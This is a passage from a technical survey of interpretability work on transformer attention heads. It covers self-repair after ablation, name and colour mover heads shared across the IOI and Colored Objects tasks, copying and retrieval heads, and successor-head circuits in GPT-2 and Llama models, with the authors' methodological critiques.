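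Some MLP neurons erase a head's output, and they also help compensate when that output is removed because they then erase less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In the model where Rushing and Nanda checked this, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

### Do backup heads switch on?

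Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as idle until another head fails, as the term "backup" suggests. When they ablated the three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' response reduces the loss. The extra drop is only half as large as the rise in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components compensated for the frozen heads.

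Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch exists. Instead of deleting the output of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, they moved it in steps towards its value on the same sentence with the names swapped. They call the position on this path the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 in the normal run, −1 after a full swap, and 0 halfway, where the output no longer favours either name. A head that switched on only when the name movers failed would stay flat for a while and then jump. For seven of the ten later heads in the circuit, the contribution instead followed roughly a straight line:

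$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

All seven slopes $\gamma$ were negative, so these heads contributed more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights and conclude that the ablation reveals a relationship already present in the normal run. The slope was −0.886 for L10H7 and −0.127 for the next head, a backup name mover. L11H10 did not fit a straight line until they controlled L10H7 as well, which made its slope nearly four times as steep.

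The two studies disagree less than their terminology suggests. Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed 0.57 in the normal run, and their response grew gradually as more name movers were missing. Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight includes both heads that suppress less and heads that copy more, so their result doesn't remove the distinction between negative and backup heads. Their evidence for an exactly straight line is also limited, because the extra doses they tested lay between the ones they had fitted, and a curve predicted those extra doses better in their larger models on a different task.

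Compensation also occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

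GPT-2 showed no such pattern. Most of the detailed work on self-repair in single heads uses GPT-2 small, so it may overstate how well a head's direct effect survives in newer models. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and did not test whether the next layer reverses any particular head's output.

### What each measurement costs

No single measurement avoids the problem, and the more reliable ones need more runs or more prior knowledge. The run counts below are for GPT-2 small's 144 heads on one batch of prompts.

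| Measurement | Effect of compensation | Cost and blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head at a time | Can hide most of the loss | 144 runs and a normal run for comparison |
| Direct effect | None from later heads, because it counts only what the head itself writes | One run covers every head, but it misses heads that work through others and includes output that later layers erase |
| Ablate a group together | None from backups inside the group | The researcher has to know the group, and there are 10,296 possible pairs alone |
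| Ablate each head with and without a known group | Shows which heads matter more once the group is gone | 284 runs for a group of three, which the researcher must already have found |

Finally, Gong and colleagues scored each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the name movers are ablated, then checked whether the documented backups ranked above other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing. The ROC-AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.603 when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablation. It was only 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

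The method was less convincing elsewhere, as its ranking agreed only weakly with directly measured repair over twelve tests on four kinds of head (average rank correlation 0.12). It also measures only the size of an effect, not its direction. A negative head like L10H7 has a smaller effect once the name movers are removed, so the method will probably rank it low even though it does much of the repair.

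Recording the sign of each effect helps with this and takes no extra computing. In the worked example, the changes of +1.2 and +0.8 show that both heads repair the answer, but only the signed values before and after (−1.5 to −0.3, and 0 to 0.8) show that they do it differently. Signed effects are harder to summarize, because a head that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half can average zero.

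The type of ablation matters too. Suppose a name mover's activation is 4 on a sentence and 2 on the version with the names swapped. The halfway point is 3, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3, far past the −1 of a full swap. Mean ablation usually lands closer to the halfway point, but not always. Ahmad and colleagues found that its dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs for L9H6, compared with 8% for L9H9.

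Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. They also recommend either holding the layer-norm scale fixed or using path patching. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, their score for finding backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

### Which heads seem to be shared

Compensation can make a head that works in two tasks look like a specialist in one. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2 logits in both tasks, and later components restore 20% of it in one task and 90% in the other. Ablating the head then has a net effect of 1.6 logits in the first task and 0.2 in the second. With a cut-off of 0.5 logits, the head is included in the circuit for the first task but not the second, although it does the same thing in both.

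A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a task doesn't use a head. The evidence is stronger if the head's direct effect is also small and ablating it together with its likely backups does no extra damage. But a head that works through other heads has a small direct effect in every task, so testing it also requires path patching.

Compensation can also add heads to a circuit. Backup name movers contribute little to IOI in the normal run, so a researcher who ablates the name movers first will find more heads in the circuit than one who doesn't. If researchers do this for only one of two tasks, or more thoroughly for one, the difference between the circuits will partly reflect the method. Rushing and Nanda also saw backup name movers copying names on more general text without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in one task, and the same head may be a main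 mover in another.

Rushing and Nanda think that most circuit findings still hold, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. The errors should mainly affect borderline heads, and they may affect some types of head more than others. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, comparisons based on single ablations will tend to find induction heads in many tasks and miss mover heads that are just as widely used.

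## Testing one head across tasks: mover heads

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a head does the same job in different tasks, and their clearest result concerns the heads that copy the answer into the prediction. They started from the IOI circuit, where name mover heads do this copying. They used path patching, which is much less affected by compensation from later heads than single ablations are.

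### How a name mover finds the right name

GPT-2 small has three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. Wang and colleagues found that these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", the right answer. Over 500 sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

These heads copy names, but their preference for "Mary" over "John" comes from the four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10), whose signal changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with its value on sentences containing unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

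A made-up example shows how much depends on the signal. Suppose that a name mover adds 3 to a name's logit when it puts all its attention on that name, and that the S-inhibition heads lower the attention score of each "John" by 2.2:

| | Attention to first "John" | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to second "John" | Effect on Mary's logit minus John's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the signal | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.0 |
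| With the signal | 9% | 82% | 9% | +1.9 |

Without the signal, the head copies all three mentions equally and wrongly favours "John", because that name occurs twice. The same OV circuit gives the right answer when the signal is present.

Wang and colleagues found that the signal has two parts, one identifying the repeated name and the other its position. They separated the two by building sentences in which one part was present and the other was reversed. Both parts mattered, but position mattered more, and together they explained the whole difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

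*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) supports this account. It found that the name movers' queries contain almost only position features, their keys contain features for position and for combinations of position and name, and their values contain mainly name features. If the query specifies a position and the OV circuit copies whatever is there, the same head could be useful in tasks that don't involve names.

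### The copying score

To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used a *copying score*. They took the residual stream at the position of a name after the first MLP layer, and passed it through the head's OV circuit, the final layer norm and the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that name. The head passes if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits, and the score is the share of names on which it passes:

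$$\text{copy}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[t_n\in\operatorname{top5}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}^{h}\,r_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t_n$ is the $n$-th name, $r_n$ is the residual stream at its position, LN is the layer norm, and $N$ is 1,000. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix for the two negative heads, which then scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

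The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a head that wrote random vectors would pass for about one name in 10,000. An average of 12% on the reversed test therefore suggests that quite a few heads lower the logits of names to some degree. Like the successor score, the copying score doesn't measure where a head attends or how large its output is. It also covers only names, so a head that passes might not copy "water" or "blue" equally well.

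### The same heads on a question about colours

For a second task, Merullo and colleagues adapted *Colored Objects*, a reasoning task from the BIG-Bench benchmark. Each prompt gives one solved example and then a new question. The question might describe a table with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. They first repeated the IOI analysis on that model.

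GPT-2 medium preferred the right name to the wrong one in all 1,000 IOI sentences. On 1,000 Colored Objects prompts, it always answered with one of the three colours in the question but often copied the wrong one. It chose the right colour 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Merullo and colleagues patched in activations from the same prompt with a different object in the question. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and continued backwards in this way.

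Many of the heads that write the answer are the same in IOI and Colored Objects. On Colored Objects, L15H14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and L16H15 for 13%. L17H4, L18H5 and L19H15 also contribute in both tasks, although L18H5 is much more important in IOI. These heads attend to colour words in Colored Objects and to names in IOI, and raise the logits of the words they attend to. Merullo and colleagues therefore call them *mover heads* rather than *name mover heads*.

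The two circuits differ mainly in how they steer the mover heads. In IOI, three *inhibition heads* (L12H3, L13H4 and one that the paper gives as both L13H13 and L13H14) direct the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, *content gatherer heads* (L11H6, L11H7, L12H15 and, to a lesser extent, L13H3) direct them towards the right colour. The content gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the question and to the word "color".

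To test this account, the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Blocking the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to "color" alone did not lower accuracy, so the object's name was the important part.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
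|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads find the second "John" | Largely the same heads find the second "pencil" |
| Steer the movers | Inhibition heads point away from the repeated name | Content gatherers point towards the object's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads | Mostly the same mover heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | L19H1, the negative mover head | L19H1 is nearly inactive |

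### What "25 of 32" counts

Merullo and colleagues report that 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit, or 78%, are in both. IOI has four heads that Colored Objects lacks (the three inhibition heads and L19H1), and Colored Objects has three content gatherers that IOI lacks. The circuits therefore contain 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from 384 heads, would share on average

$$\frac{29\times 28}{384}\approx 2.1$$

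heads, so chance can't explain an overlap of 25.

The exact percentage is less certain because it depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose after seeing the results. At each stage of path patching, they ranked all the heads by importance and kept the top 2%, about eight heads. They describe this as the smallest cut-off that included the heads they had identified for both tasks. If three of the 25 shared heads had missed the cut-off in one task, the overlap would have been 22 of 32, or 69%.

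A fixed percentage also keeps the same number of heads whether the effect is concentrated in two of them or spread across twenty. On Colored Objects, L15H14 and L16H15 together supply 41% of the logit difference, so the heads near the cut-off contribute little and their ranks may be partly noise. A count of shared heads also doesn't reflect how important each one is, so L18H5 counts the same in both tasks even though it matters much more in IOI. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

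Circuits for two arbitrary tasks do not typically overlap this much. The researchers had studied Colored Objects before and chose it because it seemed to require the same strategy, picking the answer from a list of candidates. To check that not all circuits are this similar, they analysed two other tasks. One asks for a year later than a given year, as in a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the other asks for the capital of a country.

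They report that these circuits share 22% and 25% of their components with Colored Objects. But these circuits include MLP layers, while the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects contain only attention heads. Counting only heads gives a higher overlap:

| Task | Heads in circuit | MLP layers in circuit | Heads shared with Colored Objects | Share of all components | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
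| IOI | 29 | 0 | 25 | 86% | 86% |
| Later year | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22% | 44% |
| Capital city | 7 | 9 | 4 | 25% | 57% |

IOI is still closest to Colored Objects, but by a smaller margin than in the reported percentages. The sets are also so small that a single head changes the last column by 11 or 14 percentage points.

All four heads shared by the capital-city task and Colored Objects (L16H2, L19H15, L20H6 and L20H12) are mover heads. In the capital-city task, they attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", a word that isn't in the prompt. Their output depends on what the early MLP layers have written at the position of "France", so at least part of what they do is move information about a word rather than copy the word itself.

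In larger models, the same operation recurs but the tasks share fewer heads. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. But when they tested GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads on Colored Objects, four still acted as movers and one as a negative mover. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and probably many of them can copy, so different ones may have the largest effects on each task. The top ten is also a stricter cut-off in GPT-2 XL, at about 0.8% of its heads.

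### Repairing one task with the circuit for another

Even if two tasks use the same heads, those heads may not affect each other in the same way in both. Merullo and colleagues tested whether they do by using the IOI circuit to predict what would improve GPT-2 medium's performance on Colored Objects.

The inhibition heads respond to Colored Objects prompts but don't help. They attend to all three candidate colours and the answer to the solved example, so their signal doesn't favour any colour. Replacing their output with output from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%. If the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works as it does in IOI, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong answers should lead the mover heads to pick the right colour.

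The researchers forced each of four heads, the three inhibition heads and L19H1, to put half its attention on each of the two wrong colours. In the example above, these are "black" and "yellow". They changed nothing else and let the later layers respond. The last column is the increase in the number of correct answers, out of the 504 prompts that the model had originally got wrong:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy | Extra correct answers |
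|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | |
| L19H1 | 78.1% | 285 |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% | 319 |
| All four | 93.7% | 441 |

Changing all four heads did not cause the model to get any prompt wrong that it had originally answered correctly. The gains from the two separate interventions add up to 604, so at least 100 prompts can be corrected by either intervention alone.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because both the improvement and its mechanism could be predicted from the IOI circuit. On the 496 prompts the model already got right, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points. Their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. Among the heads the researchers had not altered, those with larger direct effects on the task initially tended to gain the most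 (rank correlation 0.69).

The intervention requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a way to make GPT-2 medium better at the task. It also supplies a lot of information, because ruling out two of three candidates leaves only one. The result for L19H1 is weak evidence of shared circuitry, because this head lowers the logit of anything it attends to and would help whatever the mover heads did. L12H3, one of the inhibition heads, also lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement. The best evidence of shared circuitry is therefore the result for the inhibition heads together with the changes in the mover heads' attention. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would show how specific the effect is.

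They suggest that GPT-2 medium doesn't use its inhibition heads properly because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers, which identify the object in question, are in layers 11 to 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Some of the model's mistakes have other causes. For instance, L19H15 attends too strongly to the word "brown" and copies it when it is the wrong answer.

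### Is "name mover" a general type?

The term "name mover" seems too narrow, since some of these heads copy names in one task and colours in another. But in 2024 Tigges and colleagues noted that no one had characterised how name movers behave on ordinary text, as had been done for copy-suppression heads. When they tracked name movers through training, they identified them with Wang and colleagues' copying score, which uses only names.

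Researchers also use "mover" for several kinds of head. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes mover heads that carry information, such as the position of a sentence's subject, to the end of the text. It also lists name movers, backup name movers, and *letter movers*, which build acronyms. It says negative name movers prevent names from reaching the last position, which differs from Wang and colleagues' account.

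Letter movers copy with a small change. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) found that these heads in GPT-2 small attend to the capital letter that begins each word, then raise the logit of the same letter without the space before it, as the acronym requires. This was clearer in the combined OV circuits of all the letter movers than in that of L8H11 alone, so the operation may be spread over several heads that each do it imperfectly.

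The most systematic later study, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), identifies a head's operation from its weights. It defines an operation by a list of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score is the share of pairs for which it ranks the second word near the top of the whole vocabulary when it attends to the first. For name copying, both words in each pair are the same name, and in GPT-2 the head must rank that name first. This is stricter than the top-five rule, but a head needs to succeed on only 15% of the names to count as a name copier.

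In GPT-2 small, all three of Wang and colleagues' name movers passed, as did 21 other heads, six of which were backup name movers. By this measure, about a sixth of the model's heads can copy names. The heads outside the IOI circuit also behaved as predicted when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on short prompts ending in a name. The correlation between the scores from the weights and the scores from the heads' outputs was 0.94. The IOI circuit therefore contained only some of the heads that can copy names.

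The same study found that all five name movers and negative name movers also perform other operations. This could mean the heads do several jobs, as L12H0 does, but some of those operations may never occur on real text.

Ablation confirms that many heads can copy names. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and asked the model to repeat a name after a few examples. Random heads served as a control:

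| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing name copiers | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 133 | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143 | 100% | 3% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |

The model depends on heads in these sets, but the results don't show how many it needs. The sets include heads with very low scores, and zero-ablating so many heads can itself damage the model. In Llama-3.1 70B, average accuracy on three unrelated tasks also fell from 97% to 83%.

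There is some evidence that copying names differs from copying in general. In GPT-2 XL, the best head copied 92% of the names, but no head copied more than 52% of a list of ordinary words, possibly because names have fewer close variants competing for first place. "Water" has to outrank "water" with and without a preceding space, for example, while a common first name is nearly always capitalised.

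In the Pythia models, a head's ability to copy names, as scored from its weights, is a poor guide to whether it copies them when it can attend to the whole prompt. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between score and behaviour was 0.87 when researchers restricted each head to the name itself, but 0.38 when the head could attend anywhere. The figures for Pythia 6.9B were 0.94 and 0.47. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 either way.

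Elhelo and Geva's study covers far more than one task, but it doesn't fill the gap that Tigges and colleagues described. It examines what heads write but not where they attend, and it doesn't measure how much of a head's effect on ordinary text is copying. Researchers could adapt the ablation that McDougall and colleagues designed for L10H7 to measure this, by keeping only a name mover's boost to the words it attends to. For now, the most direct evidence on ordinary text is Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup name movers copy names there without any ablation.

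### Copying tokens and copying meanings

IOI and Colored Objects use single-token names and colours, so they can't show whether a mover head copies a token or the meaning of a word. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated the two by using words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by a word, then the same sequence again, ending with the first token of the word. They also ran a version in which the first half was different, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first run at the last random token, before the word began, and inserted it into the second run.

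Suppose the head had fetched only the next token, "w". That would not help the model predict "ax", since "w" was already in the prompt. If it had fetched the whole word, the probability of "ax" should rise. The *concept copying score* is the average increase, where $c_2$ is the second token of the word:

$$\text{concept}(h)=\operatorname{mean}\big[P(c_2\mid\text{head } h \text{ patched in})-P(c_2\mid\text{no patch})\big]$$

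The *token copying score* uses random tokens instead of words and measures the increase in the probability of the very next token.

In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads scored among the highest on both tests. In Llama-2-7b, the best token copiers attended to the next token, as ordinary induction heads do, while the best concept copiers attended to the end of the next word, where a model is more likely to store the meaning of the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call the concept copiers *concept induction heads*.

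They then mean-ablated each type and asked the models to copy or translate lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. Ablating the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but did not impair the other three tasks. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because it can use either type of head to do so.

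After 32 token heads were ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8b, after the same ablation, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The model apparently still had access to the meaning but not to the exact tokens.

The division between the two types of head isn't perfect. L11H2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b. The two types were also harder to tell apart on single-token words, which IOI uses. IOI alone therefore can't show whether name movers belong to one type or the other, or help with both.

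### Pronouns and names in longer prompts

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) adapted this distinction to pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Their prompts refer to a technician as "he", then to a customer as "she", and then require the technician's pronoun. A model can retrieve the technician's pronoun, which they treat as concept copying, or repeat the most recent pronoun, which they treat as token copying.

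They looked for both kinds of head in six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. In four of them, removing a small set of concept heads lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random heads. In OLMo-2 7B, for example, removing 11 concept heads cut accuracy from 80% to 16%. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2 9B, and in Llama-3.1 8B removing concept heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

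Token copying was usually spread over many heads with small effects. In OLMo-2 13B, removing 61 heads lowered accuracy only from 68% to 64%. Removing a single head in Qwen2.5 7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which the researchers interpret as competition between the two kinds of copying. They tested each condition on only 50 prompts, which makes the small differences uncertain but not the increase of 44 percentage points.

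The experiment doesn't show that the concept heads are movers. Trinley and colleagues patched each head's output and let the later layers respond, so a head could score highly by writing the pronoun itself or by steering a later head towards it. In IOI, this kind of test would pick out both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Path patching to the logits would distinguish the two.

Evidence about steering also comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They asked Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, to repeat a name from the prompt, such as "Einstein", while letting only a chosen window of layers attend to it. Windows of 8 to 12 layers in the first half of the model never produced the name. In the second half, a group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end could each retrieve it, while the layers around 24 contributed little.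 Blocking attention to the name in either group caused the most errors.

This depth roughly matches GPT-2 medium, where the movers are in about the last third of the layers. But He and colleagues studied whole layers, so their result doesn't show whether a few mover heads do the copying or many heads share it.

They also stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while leaving the final position free to attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often failed completely. There, the final position attended much less to the name, and restoring this attention fixed almost all the failures.

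As in IOI, the copying step depends on information that other positions gathered earlier. In IOI this information helps the model choose between two names. With only one person to name, it still affects how strongly the model attends to the name and whether the model gets the exact tokens right. Letting the other words attend to the name in just layers 5 and 6 restored much of the accuracy.

### Retrieval heads, and which heads are the same

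Researchers also define *retrieval heads* by copying, in this case from long texts. The standard test hides a sentence in a long document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Each time the model produces a token from the hidden sentence, a head scores a point if it attends most to that token in the sentence. Its retrieval score is the number of points divided by the length of the hidden sentence, and a head with a score of at least 0.01 counts as a retrieval head.

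The definition covers only attention, so it can include heads that don't copy. A copy-suppression head would probably meet it, for example, even though it lowers the logit of the word it attends to. The threshold is also low. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, found 183 to 212 retrieval heads in each of three models, or 18% to 26% of the model's heads.

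They ran the test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. The share of retrieval heads that passed in all five languages was 57.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Phi-3.5. Between 12% and 26% passed in only one language. So the languages share much of the retrieval mechanism, although the low threshold may have made some small differences in score look like specialisation.

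Patel and colleagues also hid the sentence in one language and asked for the answer in another. *Retrieval-transition heads* attend to the word whose translation the model is producing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 15 highest-scoring heads of each type had two heads in common for English, and the top 50 had 26. The researchers consider this overlap low, but two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would share about three. The two types therefore seem related, though their highest-scoring heads mostly differ.

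Retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads both matter for tasks in a single language. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.3% accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test. Its accuracy fell to 25.5% when Patel and colleagues masked 25 random heads, to 12.1% when they masked 25 retrieval heads, and to 8.6% when they masked 25 retrieval-transition heads.

The table compares the various types of copying head:

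| Comparison | Are they the same heads? |
|---|---|
| Movers in IOI and Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium | Mostly |
| The same, GPT-2 XL | None of the top ten, though some of the IOI heads are movers in both tasks |
| Movers in Colored Objects and capital-city heads, GPT-2 medium | Four of seven |
| Token and concept induction heads | Mostly different |
| Retrieval heads in five languages | 42% to 58% are the same in all five |
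| Retrieval and retrieval-transition heads, Qwen2.5-7B | Partly: 26 of the top 50 for English |
| Concept induction heads and heads that copy pronouns | Unknown: similar tests, but no comparison of the heads |
| Name movers and concept induction, pronoun or retrieval heads | Unknown |

The studies are hard to compare partly because they mostly use different models. Wang and colleagues' name movers are in GPT-2 small, while the work on retrieval and concept copying uses models at least twenty times larger. But Patel and colleagues and Trinley and colleagues both studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so their lists of heads could be compared directly. Calculating each listed head's copying score and direct effect would also show which of the retrieval and pronoun heads raise the logit of the word they attend to, as a mover head does, and which only influence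 where later heads attend.

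## Testing one head across tasks: successor heads

A successor head's weights show that it can turn "4" into "5". To continue "Lamp lost in March. Egg lost in April. Ham lost in May. Book lost in June. Table lost in", a model also has to ignore the objects, detect that the months are in order and find the latest one before naming the next. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez looked for all the components that GPT-2 small uses on such prompts, with sequences of months, numerals or number words.

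### Pruning GPT-2 small down to a circuit

Each prompt contains four sequence items from the range 1 to 12, and the three tasks use the same sentences with different sequence words. Lan and colleagues measured the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt ("July" minus "June" in the example above). They mean-ablated components using corrupted prompts, which have the same sentences but random items of the same kind ("8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3"). This removes the order, but the items are still numbers.

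They then pruned the model step by step:

1. Start with all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in the circuit.
2. Going from the last layer to the first, ablate one component along with everything already removed.
3. If at least 80% of the full model's logit difference remains, remove the component for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Go through the layers again in the opposite direction, and continue until a whole pass removes nothing.

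Afterwards they pruned the connections between the remaining components in a similar way. The final circuits contain 14 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months, and eight heads are in all three. Random sets of those sizes would share on average

$$\frac{14\times 19\times 13}{144^2}\approx 0.17$$

heads, so the overlap isn't chance. The exact membership is less reliable, because it depends on the order of pruning. If two heads do the same job, the method removes the one it reaches first and keeps the other. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well, but the most important heads were in most of them.

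### From detecting a sequence to naming the next item

Lan and colleagues relied largely on attention patterns to infer what the main shared heads do. L1H5 links items of the same kind, such as one month and an earlier month. L4H4 is more selective, and in prompts with the months in order and the numerals shuffled, it linked only the months. L7H11, which they call a sequence detection head, seems to bring this information to the end of the prompt, where it attends more to recent items than to earlier ones. L9H1, the successor head, receives input from L4H4 and L7H11 and attends strongly only to the most recent item.

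The table shows how much of the logit difference disappears when the researchers ablate each head. The first number in each cell is the loss when only the circuit is running, and the second is the loss when the rest of the model is intact:

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| L7H11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| L9H1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

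To check that L9H1 increments, Lan and colleagues used a variant of the successor score that measures how often the next item's logit is among the five highest in the whole vocabulary. L9H1 scored 87.37% on the numerals 1 to 97, close to its 90.63% on number words, while the average head again scored about 3%. The top five also included the attended numeral 59% of the time, so the head copies as well as increments.

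For months, ablating L9H1 removes over 40% of the logit difference, even though the head produces ranks instead of month names and raised the next rank for only 31.25% of months. Its contribution to "September" therefore probably goes through later components that can turn a rank into a month.

The MLP in layer 9 is a likely candidate for the incrementing, since it comes directly after L9H1. Ablating it removed 71% of the logit difference for numerals and 84% for the other two tasks, far more than ablating L9H1 did. In the logit lens, the provisional prediction changed from the last item to the next one between the MLPs of layers 8 and 9 in 91% to 99.7% of prompts, depending on the task. Lan and colleagues conclude that the MLP does most of the incrementing and that L9H1 may only boost the result or act as a backup. The logit lens result can't distinguish the MLP's contribution from L9H1's,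 because L9H1 also writes its output between those two points, but the ablations support their conclusion.

The months circuit also includes L10H7, the copy-suppression head. Removing it reduces the logit difference by 13%. Before layer 9 the model predicts "June" again, which is the kind of prediction that L10H7 suppresses. The logit difference subtracts the logit of "June", so lowering that logit counts as progress towards "July". The head probably does the same thing here as on ordinary text, which helps in this task.

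### Does the model need the successor head?

Removing L9H1 from the full GPT-2 small model reduces its logit difference on numerals by only 9%, compared with 35% when only the circuit is running. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned backup paths for numerals. Pruning removes such paths, so ablations inside a pruned circuit can overstate how much the whole model depends on a head.

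Gould and colleagues cite their 64 numbered-list prompts, on which L12H0 always had the largest direct effect, as evidence that successor heads are necessary for incrementing. But a head can have the largest direct effect without being necessary. Suppose the right number has a logit of 14 and the best wrong one has 10, and L12H0 contributes 2 of the 14 while no other head contributes more than 0.5. L12H0 ranks first, but without it the right number still has the higher logit, 12 to 10. Testing necessity would require ablating the head, recomputing the later layers, and counting how many lists the model still numbers correctly.

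Gould and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B could predict the next item in a sequence without the layers after the first MLP layer. They read a prediction from that layer's output with the *tuned lens*, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. The prediction was the next item less than 1% of the time. More often it was a word that commonly follows in text, such as "time" after "first". They conclude that the successor head is critical, but the experiment shows only that some later component must do the incrementing. That component could be an MLP, as it mostly seems to be in GPT-2 small.

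### One task in three vocabularies

Lan and colleagues also kept one task's circuit, ablated everything else, and ran the model on each task. A score of 100% means that the logit difference is as large as the full model's:

| Circuit kept | Numerals task | Number-word task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
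| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks even though it includes every MLP layer and 26 heads, so a circuit's size alone doesn't enable it to continue a sequence. The numerals circuit does better on months than both the months circuit and the full model. Pruning stops at around 80% by design, and the ablations evidently remove some components that hurt the model on months.

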